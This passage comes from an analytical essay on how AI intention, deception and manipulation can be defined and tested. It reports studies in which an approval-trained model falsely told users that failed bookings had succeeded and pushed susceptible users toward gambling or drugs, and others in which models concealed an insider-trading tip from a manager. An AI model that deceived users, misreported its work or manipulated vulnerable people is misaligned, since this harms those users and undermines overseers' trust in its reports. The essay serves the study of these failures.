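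These examples illustrate how to apply the definition. They don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved in these ways, because the paper includes only single exchanges and gives no sample sizes. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to prompt changes across a wide range of tasks, so it is close enough to robustly optimal for the theorem to apply approximately. But in their conclusion they say it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

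### Telling a model that an outcome is certain

An intervention in a causal model changes only one variable and its effects. Adding a sentence to a prompt is much less precise, because it also gives the language model evidence about who the user is and what she wants, which can change which reply would be appropriate. Similarly, if an aunt gives her nephew money to test whether he was visiting for it, he might keep visiting to thank her.

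The heart-attack prompt has this weakness. Advising the user to take a drug may be more responsible when paramedics are about to arrive, so GPT-4 might have held back the advice at first because self-treatment seemed dangerous, then given it once it seemed safer. Its reply would then have changed even if it had never aimed to get the user to call for help.

Ward and colleagues report a case that is clearly a problem for the test. GPT-4 translated a foreign-language text containing hazardous instructions when a user asked it to, but refused when he repeated the request and added that he already knew how to do what the text described. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain, a naive application of the definition implies that it originally translated the text to give him that knowledge.

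Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this case. On the first, the definition is wrong here because the researchers have misidentified GPT-4's causal model. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence stated it, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. It would then have given the user hazardous knowledge unintentionally. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. It may then have intended to give the user the knowledge the first time.

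The second reading makes the definition too easy to defend. If the added sentence changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve, we can learn little from the refusal about its earlier aim. A better experiment would include a third prompt that named the hazardous subject without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name, rather than the user's supposed knowledge, would probably explain the original refusal.

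Longer conversations add another complication. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which uses "intent" for the user's instruction to an AI agent, points out that a different instruction can change how the agent acts and, in turn, how its surroundings respond. Working out what would have happened therefore requires simulating both the agent and its surroundings. In a test for manipulation, the surroundings include the target, so researchers would need a believable simulation of how the target would have replied.

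### When two replies count as the same policy

A language model rarely writes the same reply twice, even to the same prompt. If any difference in wording counted as a change of policy, almost every test would indicate an intention. Ward and colleagues count only differences in meaning, but acknowledge that these can be hard to identify.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to make such comparisons. In its example, a model playing a text adventure with numbered options meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The task is to infer what the model would have done if it had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Methods that work with the individual words or symbols a model produces make option 2 more likely because the model chose "2" before, even though hiding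 was cautious and facing a lion is not.

Their method therefore sorts actions by meaning, for instance into cautious and courageous ones, and proceeds in three steps:

1. From the cautious choice in the woods, infer the likely values of the unobserved random factors that link the situation to the meaning of the action.
2. Use those values to predict whether the model would be cautious or courageous in the jungle.
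3. Convert the prediction back into probabilities for the options available there.

The method needs only samples of the model's output. In tests on a choice-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than a word-by-word method did.

The result depends on how the chatbot's responses are categorized. Pona and colleagues warn against making the categories too coarse or too fine, and leave the choice to experts or a second language model. Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot stops flattering a user when told that she is already delighted with it. If the only categories are "answers" and "refuses", the researcher will see no change even if the flattery stops. "Deserved praise" and "flattery" would be more useful categories, but telling them apart requires a standard for how much praise the user's work deserves.

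Even with good categories, researchers need to run each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurs, because a chatbot that flatters users 80% of the time will sometimes give an honest answer by chance.

### Degrees of intention

The behavioural definition gives a yes-or-no answer. Cano Córdoba instead measures how far a system's behaviour favours an outcome, using a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities. The *intention quotient* at a given state is

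ρ = (P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

Here P<sub>π</sub> is the probability that the system's policy will reach the outcome, and P<sub>max</sub> and P<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could achieve. The denominator is the system's *agency*, or how much difference its choices could make. Suppose a chatbot could make a user believe in a bad business plan between 10% and 90% of the time, and its actual policy does so 70% of the time. Its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

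Cano Córdoba assesses a sequence of events by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the system had more agency. The thesis applies this method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked the view. If average agency is at least 0.5, an average quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it. The thesis describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary.

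In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because the car could have done little to change the result. The analysis therefore included similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. With a total of 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, which was enough to conclude that the car had shown evidence of intention. This conclusion was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. A cautious driver scored 0.14, while a reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53 and remained between the thresholds even after 100 scenarios.

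The middle score is appealing for recklessness, such as that of the fundraiser who never asks whether his sad stories are typical. But the measure does not distinguish aims from side effects. Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, which would be safe if he did nothing, so his intention quotient for destroying the car is 1. A chatbot that made users lonely merely by keeping them talking could also score highly for causing loneliness. The quotient may be good for finding outcomes worth investigating, but researchers would still have to make those outcomes certain to learn whether they were reasons for the policy.

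The measure also ignores beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and so speeds through slow zones. The measure would count this as evidence that the car intends to speed, even though it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this result, arguing that for other road users the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function. The prediction can assume any level of competence, from poor to optimal, and the score uses the level that predicts best. A system therefore doesn't have to be optimal to count as having a goal, which would be helpful for language models. However, the score measures how strongly a system pursues a goal overall, and does not identify which effects on a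 user were reasons for a particular reply.

### Training on users' approval

Williams and Carroll's experiment is closer to the situation that produced the flattering version of ChatGPT. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, then trained the model on both. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

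In some conversations, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The same reward produced a new tactic when the old one was blocked, which suggests that approval was driving the behaviour.

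In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as gambling or drug use, and others did not. The model could identify these susceptible users even without a description of them as gullible. In one follow-up, half the users were susceptible and both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another follow-up, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when profiles described users as gullible.

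This is good evidence that training made the model sensitive to which tactics work on which users, but weaker evidence that the model intended to influence anyone. As the colour experiment shows, a model could learn to encourage users who like red without representing their susceptibility, let alone choosing its words because of it. The researchers varied the kind of user. To apply the behavioural test, they would have to make the user's approval certain and see whether the manipulation stopped.

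Williams and Carroll also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, though its reasoning often showed that it was willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. They note that this would look like evidence of intent, as Ward and colleagues define it, if the written reasoning were accurate, but earlier research has found that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

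In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, a setting closer to advertising and politics than earlier experiments. *LLM Hypnosis* shows that ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers by giving a small amount of malicious feedback. Those users clearly intend to mislead people, but the model may only be repeating what they have trained it to say.

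Akbulut and colleagues replaced simulated users with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. They counted the model's manipulative cues, measured how much the conversations changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, and examined which cues were associated with which changes. This can show whether a tactic is associated with success, but not whether the model used it in order to succeed. It could help to add conversations in which participants agree at the start to whatever the model has been told to obtain. If the cues were much rarer in these conversations, that would be evidence that the model had been using them to win agreement, provided the researchers could rule out the simpler explanation that the model has less to argue about with people who already agree.

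## What must be added to intention to get manipulation

A recommender can keep people watching by matching their tastes or by showing everyone addictive content, and it intends them to watch under either policy. Ward and colleagues label the first policy "helpful" and the second "manipulative", but their model contains only the user's preference, the content, whether the user watches, and the reward, none of which corresponds to these labels.

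The two policies get people to watch in different ways. Ward and colleagues describe an intervention that replaces the user with someone who is not tempted by addictive content. Matching this person's taste would still earn 1, but addictive content would earn 0. So addictive content works only because of its effect on the user's mind, and the model has no variable for that effect.

### Craving as a means

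The following extension is not in the paper by Ward and colleagues, and its numbers are invented. Addictive content causes a craving that makes a user watch whatever the recommender shows. One user in five is tired and watches only if she has the craving. The others also watch anything that matches their taste, even without the craving. The recommender can't detect which users are tired.

| Policy | Rested users (80%) | Tired users (20%) | Average |
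|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the user's preference | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The recommender shows addictive content, which earns the most. To test whether it intends the craving, we use the helpful policy as the reference policy. If tired users were certain to have the craving whatever the recommender showed them, they would watch the matching shows too, and the helpful policy would earn 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The craving therefore accounts for the whole advantage of addictive content. It must be certain for all tired users to remove that advantage, because if it were certain only for those who like comedy, the helpful policy would earn just 0.9. So the recommender intentionally causes the craving in tired users.

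Rested users also get the craving, but they would have watched a matching show without it. Making their craving certain adds nothing, so their craving is a side effect relative to the helpful policy.

The two policies now differ in what they intend. The helpful policy causes no craving, so it can't intend one, whichever alternative we compare it with.

This result depends on how the craving works. If it made people watch addictive content and nothing else, tired users would ignore a matching comedy even when they had the craving, and the helpful policy would stay at 0.8. The definition would then count the watching as intended but not the craving, even though the craving is how the recommender gets them to watch. The same thing happened with the polarised users, who clicked only on political posts. Anyone who uses the definition to look for manipulation has to check whether the mental state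 would still benefit the system if the system changed its behavior.

### Which alternative to compare with

Without the tired users, the helpful and addictive policies both earn 1. If the comparison is with the helpful policy, there is no advantage to explain, so the recommender intends nothing, even though every user still gets the craving if it shows addictive content. If the comparison is with always showing comedy, which now earns 0.5, the recommender does intend the craving in users who prefer drama, because with the craving they would have watched comedy too.

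One option is to allow only honest reference policies, on the grounds that people manipulate to get more than honesty would bring them. This would help a designer see how much an agent would lose by being honest, but it would miss manipulation that gains nothing over honesty. Suppose a salesman lies to make a sale, knowing that the customer would also have bought after an honest pitch. Comparing his lie with saying nothing shows that he lied to make the sale, and comparing addictive content with comedy does the same for the recommender.

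When the alternative is showing everyone the wrong genre, the system intends the craving in all its users. Saying that a system intended an effect on someone's mind therefore means little without saying what else the system could have done.

The theorem that links behavioral and subjective intention covers only agents that would never switch from the helpful policy to addictive content unless doing so earned more reward. Training does not ensure that a system meets this condition, because the reward does not favor the better of two policies that earn the same amount.

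### The fault in the craving

A craving is not necessarily objectionable just because a system intends it. A baker may count on the smell of fresh bread to make people want some. The recommender seems objectionable because its users want to watch the programme more than they themselves think it deserves.

We can add a variable for this fault, with an arrow from the craving to the fault but none from the fault to watching or to utility. If the fault were certain, the helpful policy would still earn 0.8, so the fault explains none of the advantage of addictive content, and the requirement that no smaller set would do excludes it. Ward and colleagues' path theorem shows that an agent can't intend an outcome that has no path to its utility. The fault can therefore only be a side effect, whatever the numbers, even if the recommender has a perfect record of which cravings are faulty.

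Most human manipulators are in the same position, since they aim at a faulty state of mind without wanting it to be faulty. There could be exceptions. If the platform also sold an app to people who wanted to watch less, it would earn extra money because the cravings were faulty, and the recommender could then intend the fault as well.

The result also depends on treating the craving and its fault as separate variables. If the recommender's model merged them into one variable, "faulty craving", the recommender would intend it, just as merging two variables changed the verdict in the trolley case. But the calculation would be the same if we renamed that variable "healthy enthusiasm".

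So the fault has to enter the definition as a separate condition. Researchers have proposed a condition of this kind for beliefs.

### Intention plus a false belief

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates a definition of deception that Ward and three co-authors published in 2023. It uses *structural causal games*, which are causal models with several agents, each with its own decisions and utility. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

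1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The first condition uses functional intention. The third compares the target's belief with the influencer's own, so it resembles the mismatch in Noggle's account, though only for beliefs.

To apply it to software, we need a way to tell what a program believes. Under this definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. If it would act the same way in both cases, we can't tell from its behavior whether it believes φ. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes a similarly pragmatic view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps us predict what it will do.

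In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) apply the definition to a small war game. An army is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. He can defend or retreat, and an enemy who sees his choice decides whether to attack. The commander gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 if he defends with a strong army or retreats with a weak one. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The commander's best policy is always to defend, and the enemy's is to attack only an army that retreats.

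Suppose the army is weak. The commander defends and the enemy holds back. The enemy would have attacked if he had known the army was weak, so he falsely believes it is strong. The commander gets 2 by defending, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and leave him with 1. If he were certain the enemy would hold back, he would retreat and get 3. He therefore intends the enemy to hold back. Under the definition of belief, he also doesn't believe the army is strong, because he would defend whether it was strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so he deceives the enemy.

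The commander meets the third condition only because his behavior reveals no belief about the army's strength. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adapts the definition to algorithms and rewords this condition to require that the algorithm not operate as though φ is true, and that "its behavior would differ if φ were actually true". The commander's behavior would not differ, so under the reworded condition he would no longer count as deceiving anyone.

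A chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant is in the same position. It can count as deceiving a user with a bad plan under the original wording, but not under the new one, because it would have said the same about a good plan. The original wording seems better, since not caring whether praise is true is a poor excuse for giving it, although that wording also puts speakers with no opinion in the same category as liars.

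### Problems with the definition of deception

The definition requires S to intend T's *decision*, but not T's false belief, so taken literally it covers some honest people. For example, a doctor might give a patient good reasons to take a drug, and he agrees, but only because he also thinks it will cure his baldness. The doctor knows it won't, and doesn't know that he believes it will. She intentionally causes his decision, he acts on a false belief, and she doesn't share that belief, so by the definition she deceives him. Sahbane and colleagues also define deception informally as intentionally causing a false belief that one doesn't hold. That definition would exclude the doctor.

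The requirement that φ be false excludes the lucky liar, whose claim about the roof turned out to be true. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead uses a formal definition that requires the target's belief to differ from the *signaler's* but allows the target's belief to be true. The target's response must also make sense given that belief, and must actually or potentially benefit the signaler. The survey leaves out intention, but its standard for beliefs is closer to Noggle's because it depends on what the influencer thinks.

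Despite these problems, adding a condition about truth is useful in training. Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception. One used path-specific objectives to remove the agent's influence over the other player's decision during training. The other, *shielding*, let the agent adopt a better policy only if a check found it was not deceptive compared with a safe reference policy. In the war game, both methods produced an honest commander.

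In a second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on the number. The first player usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten she would gain more from a particular wrong one. The agent trained without influence learned nothing, because influencing the bet was its only way to earn anything. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. These games are tiny, though. The check goes through every possible setting, which may not be feasible in a realistic game. The method also needs a safe policy to start from.

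### Is misleading someone the reason?

A language model may make a false statement for reasons unrelated to its effect on the listener. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether that effect mattered in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had traded on a tip about a merger, and then had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one version, the manager who would read the report did not know about the tip. In the other, she already knew, so a false answer could not mislead her.

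With the payoff held neutral, Gemma's preference for the false answer was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The differences were much larger for positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

This is close to Ward and colleagues' test of intention, except that Shkolnikov makes the outcome impossible rather than certain. The result is good evidence that what the listener knew affected the models' answer. It is less clear whether what the models stood to gain from concealing the tip also affected it. Telling them that their objective was to maximise quarterly returns made them conceal the tip more often, even when concealment would forfeit the profits. If they had been concealing it for the sake of the profits, the instruction should have made them conceal it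 less often in that case. Shkolnikov describes this comparison as exploratory, partly because checks suggested that the models had not represented the payoffs reliably.

### Guilt trips and flattery

The definition of deception covers more than lies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes a game character built to mislead players, which were themselves language models. In 95.8% of its deceptions, the character used true statements and selective framing instead of fabrication. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real plane crashes.

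But the definition requires a false belief. A mother might remind her son how much she gave up for him. Everything she says may be true, and he may draw no false conclusion from it, but he cancels his plans and visits her because he feels guilty. Even if his guilt rests on a false belief, such as that he owes her the visit, she probably believes it too, in which case the third condition fails.

Some flattery counts as deception, such as telling a user that a bad plan is brilliant. But a salesman who sincerely admires a customer's taste, and says so to make her more receptive to an overpriced warranty, has told her nothing false. The recommender doesn't need to deceive the tired user either, since the user may know that the programme is bad.

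*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* distinguishes persuasion from deception by whether the influencer acts as though the claim it promotes is true. By that test, the mother is merely persuading her son. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation because manipulation need not involve false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues classify deception the same way.

An earlier paper led by Kenton, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), proposes a definition that covers these cases. Its examples include charming people with compliments, making them feel guilty, suggesting that their friends would disapprove, and threatening to stop talking to them. A language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and the response has at least one of these causes:

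- The communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost if she doesn't do what it says.

These causes match the three families of philosophical accounts, so the paper doesn't have to choose one account. The paper also doesn't require intent. An agent benefits if it gets a higher reward or a lower loss, which engineers can often measure.

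If the craving is faulty, the addictive recommender manipulates by this definition, whether or not any of its users are tired. Users watch because of the craving, and the recommender earns reward when they do. This holds even if an honest policy could have earned as much.

The disadvantage is that the definition is very broad. The paper acknowledges that it covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that rely on a momentary false belief. It suggests that some entertainment might not count if the agent makes clear that it is meant to entertain. Otherwise, the paper favors detecting all such behavior, including behavior that benefits people. That is reasonable for monitoring a system, but the definition is too broad to serve as the basis for a ban, which would cover most novels.

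### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, they call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This definition leaves out harm. Ward and colleagues object that the meaning of acting "as if" is unclear, and offer their definition of intention as a more precise alternative.

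We have good reason not to require an incentive if we mainly care about what happens to people. A chatbot that learned guilt trips from novels may pressure a lonely user as much as one that earned reward for using them. But without this requirement, ordinary errors could count as manipulation. Suppose a bug makes a navigation app report that a bridge is closed, and drivers take a long detour. They act on a false belief, but the app gains nothing. To exclude such errors, *Alignment of Language Agents* requires that the system benefit. It adds that designers can control what benefits the system but can't eliminate all errors, because errors have too many causes.

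A system's incentives can also change while its reward stays the same. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power over people usually has little to gain from trying to change them. A more persuasive successor with the same reward could have a strong incentive to try.

They define intent more loosely than Ward and colleagues do. A system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. Shkolnikov gives an example of why intent seems necessary. A program tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This announcement looks like a plan to deceive, but the program didn't choose the words for their effect on anyone.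 Language models also choose words partly at random, and Shkolnikov found that they sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned a higher probability to the true one.

The rested users are a case against requiring intent. With the helpful policy as the baseline, the recommender intends the craving in tired users but not in rested ones. Yet both groups get the same craving from the same content and may find it equally hard to stop watching, so a rule that protected only the tired users would be strange.

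Lawmakers also differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market has to be intentional to be unlawful in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses amendments adopted by the European Parliament in June 2023 that would have banned "purposefully manipulative" techniques if they had the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. This wording seems to require that the technique be purposeful, but not that the distortion be intended.

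### Covertness

Recent definitions differ on whether manipulation must be covert. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations with language models, defines it as strategic and covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation is often covert.

Guilt trips are a reason to prefer the weaker wording. Franklin and colleagues use them to argue that people can know they are being manipulated. The son may see what his mother is doing and visit her anyway. Under Carroll and colleagues' quick test, he would count as either persuaded or coerced, but neither label fits well, because he may resent the visit and she hasn't threatened him.

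If covertness doesn't matter at all, though, it becomes hard to exclude some influence that people ask for from manipulation. Suppose a woman reads how a fitness app will make her crave her morning run, then asks it to do so. The app intends the craving and earns money if she keeps running. It would be odd to say that it manipulates her, because she knew what she was agreeing to. Carroll and colleagues value openness because people can't consent to influence they don't notice and may fail to resist it.

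It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques. It covers influence when people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. The son notices his mother's guilt trip but may underestimate its effect on him, so even that could be partly covert. But under this definition, nearly all influence by AI systems is covert, because even their designers don't fully understand how the systems work.

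Asking users whether a system changed their behavior is not a reliable solution. Carroll and colleagues warn that users can be wrong about how a system operates, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

### Harm

The main reason not to make harm a requirement for manipulation is that well-meant influence may also be manipulative. If a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues treat such nudges as possible examples of beneficial manipulation. One could reply that the nudge does harm people by overriding their autonomy or deliberation, but then requiring harm would add little to the definition, because any influence that bypasses reason would count as harmful.

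The maths tutor is the best reason to keep the harm requirement. It benefits its students, but it still meets the conditions of incentive and intent. It also meets the condition of covertness, since most students probably don't know how it chooses their exercises.

Whether influence harms someone depends on how she would have fared without it. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person overall exactly when she would have been better off had it not occurred. Addictive content probably harms a tired user who would otherwise have gone to bed. A rested user would have watched something anyway, so whether the content harms her depends on what she would have seen instead. That could be a random selection, the newest posts or a competitor's recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues see no neutral way to choose among them.

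They suggest asking users instead. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Their answers would reflect their own standards, which the recommender's reward leaves out. But a platform that profits from a craving has little reason to ask, and someone whose tastes have changed may approve of the change because they now judge it by their new tastes.

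Harming someone is also different from causing a fault in their mental state. A friend who lies to get a sick man to see a doctor gives him a false belief but may save his life, while a tutor who teaches only the truth could still make a student miserable. A definition of manipulation that requires harm excuses the friend and may condemn the tutor. A definition that requires a faulty mental state condemns the friend and excuses the tutor, which seems closer to what most people mean by manipulation. But to apply it to a recommender, someone has to decide how strongly a person should want to watch a programme, and the recommender's reward doesn't provide that standard because it depends only on whether the person watches.

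## Accounts on which manipulation needs no intention

Under the formal definitions, a recommender can give all its users the same craving but intend it in only some of them. Several philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intention, at least when machines do it. They look for something else that separates manipulation from accidental influence, rather than a better definition of intention.

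### Influence that occurs because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson make this argument in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Their Cardiff University blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) restates it with an example. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this, so if anything manipulated these viewers, it seems to have been the algorithm, which doesn't appear to have intentions.

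A definition of manipulation that drops intention and includes every influence that bypasses rational decision-making is too broad. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed Daniel's reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a behavior or feature that influences someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to influence that person, or relevantly similar people, in that way. The Instagram algorithm meets this condition, because it shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's appearance does not meet it, since he looks the way he does for reasons that have nothing to do with Daniel.

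Some invented variations show what the condition requires. Suppose a streak of mud on a speed sign makes an 8 look like a 3, and drivers slow down. The mud gives them a false belief, but it doesn't meet the condition because it isn't there because of that effect. If the villagers notice and decide not to wash it off, the effect does help to explain why the mud is still there. The villagers have an intention, but the condition can be met without one. A restaurant's seating software might learn that Daniel orders more wine when he sits near people who look like his ex, and seat him near them as a result. The seating plan now meets the condition, although the stranger at the next table still manipulates nobody.

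Even an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, could meet it. Suppose developers reward an oracle for accurate predictions about banks, and customers read each prediction before anyone can check it. A prediction that a bank will fail could start a panic that makes the bank fail. If training reinforced such predictions because the panic made them come true, the oracle makes them partly because they frighten people. If the developers had trained the oracle only on past events, which its answers couldn't affect, the same prediction might cause the same panic, but the panic would not explain why the oracle made the prediction.

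Meeting the condition is not enough for manipulation. The maths tutor meets it by choosing exercises because they change what students believe, but this isn't manipulation because the exercises engage the students' reason. The account therefore still needs a standard for good reasoning, which can't come from the influencer because the influencer may not have one.

### Explanation by training

The explanatory condition depends on why a behavior exists, which can be entirely a matter of its history, whereas functional intention depends on what an agent would do if an outcome were certain. An algorithm that keeps whichever version of an interface raises engagement may produce a fixed set of pages. The pages don't adapt to anything, so they have no behavioral intention, but their flattering messages meet the explanatory condition if they survived testing because flattered people came back. The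 behavior of a trained policy that no longer learns can meet the condition in the same way, though Kenton and colleagues generally don't count such a policy as an agent.

The condition also gives a better result in the click example, where neither formal definition counts the polarisation as intended. If political posts did not tend to polarise anyone, they would earn an average of 1 click, against 2 for apolitical posts, and the recommender would show apolitical posts instead. The tendency of political posts to polarise therefore helps to explain why the recommender shows them.

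Similarly, the recommender that shows everyone addictive content can't distinguish tired users from rested ones, so the effect on tired users explains why rested users see the same content. If rested users are "relevantly similar" to tired ones, as seems plausible, the condition gives the same result for both groups, whereas functional intention does not.

It is less clear how far back the explanation may reach. A language model that copies a guilt trip from its training data may gain nothing from the reader's guilt. But people write guilt trips partly because guilt trips work, so their effect on people is part of the reason the model produces them. If that is enough, much imitation meets the condition, and explanations by evolution might have to count too. A baby's cry moves parents before they have time to reflect, and babies cry partly because crying had this effect on earlier generations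 of parents, yet few people would call a baby manipulative. One could allow explanations by training and exclude explanations by evolution, but this would need some justification.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks the condition is a step in the right direction but objects that nobody can explain many of the outputs of complex neural networks. This is a serious problem for a single output, but researchers could test a pattern of behavior by retraining the system with simulated users whom the suspect tactic doesn't affect. If the tactic no longer appeared, its effect on users was probably part of the reason the original system used it. An outside critic could rarely run this experiment on a commercial platform.

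### Loose talk and revised concepts

Pepp and colleagues also consider two other ways to make sense of manipulative machines. One is that people who say an algorithm manipulates us are speaking loosely, and might mean that its designers or the company that runs it manipulate us. This works for a scammer who uses a chatbot to write emails, but not for the Instagram engineer, who did not intend to manipulate anyone.

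Another loose way of talking treats machine manipulation as an analogy. The philosopher Sven Nyholm uses the term "manipulation-like" influence, which lets us describe what software does to people without claiming that the software has a mind. This may be enough for a worried user or a regulator. But the stranger's effect on Daniel also resembles manipulation in some ways, so we would still have to say which resemblances matter, and we would probably end up with something like the explanatory condition.

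The other option is to revise the concept so that it covers machines. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards for judging a definition. By the narrow standard, a good definition covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. By the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using the definition matter too. For instance, a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden implies that exposing it ends it. This encourages regulators to teach users to spot tricks, when it might be better to stop companies from using them.

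Klenk leaves open how much these effects should count against accuracy, but he thinks there are limits to revision. Suppose a chatbot convinces its users that covertly exploiting their biases is a legitimate form of persuasion. Designers guided entirely by what users call manipulation would then have to approve of the chatbot, which can't be right.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition still involves purpose but doesn't require an attempt to lead anyone astray. On his *indifference view*, a manipulator aims to influence someone effectively but doesn't choose the means in order to reveal reasons to that person. Suppose a fraudster has an AI system write a message that seems to come from a child in distress. Noggle's account focuses on the attempt to trick the parent, while Klenk's focuses on the fraudster's willingness to use whatever worked.

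In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) says he used to call this attitude "carelessness" but found the word misleading, since manipulators may plan with great care. But they don't care whether their methods show the target why she should do or believe something. The view is close to Baron's account of manipulation as recklessness.

The definition can apply to machines because Klenk interprets purpose as function. A subscription page that makes cancelling slow and tiring has the function of keeping customers, even if nobody at the company specifically intended that. YouTube's "watch next" suggestions have the function of keeping people watching. Neither has the function of giving people reasons to stay, so both count as manipulative. A machine can therefore manipulate without having ideals to depart from.

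This account may count too much influence as manipulation. A system that can't care about anything can't care about revealing reasons, so all its purposeful influence on people would seem to be manipulation. Klenk acknowledges the danger that generative AI will turn out to be *necessarily* manipulative, which would erase the distinction between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

It could also help here to interpret indifference functionally, so that whether a system is indifferent depends on what shaped its behavior rather than on whether it has feelings. A smoke alarm cares about nothing, but it is loud in order to alert people to a fire, which gives them a reason to leave the building. If developers similarly trained a chatbot to give arguments that hold up when people check them, part of the function of its word choice would be to reveal reasons.

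This answer is hard to combine with Klenk's verdict on the politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes. He thinks she manipulates, since she cares only about whether her tactics work. A maths tutor trained to raise test scores is in much the same position, because it explains things only to the extent that doing so raises scores. If she manipulates, it seems that the tutor does too, along with most systems trained on a measurable reward. One could reply that the tutor's designers chose test scores because they wanted students to understand maths. But that would show only that the designers aren't indifferent, and we would no longer be judging the system itself.

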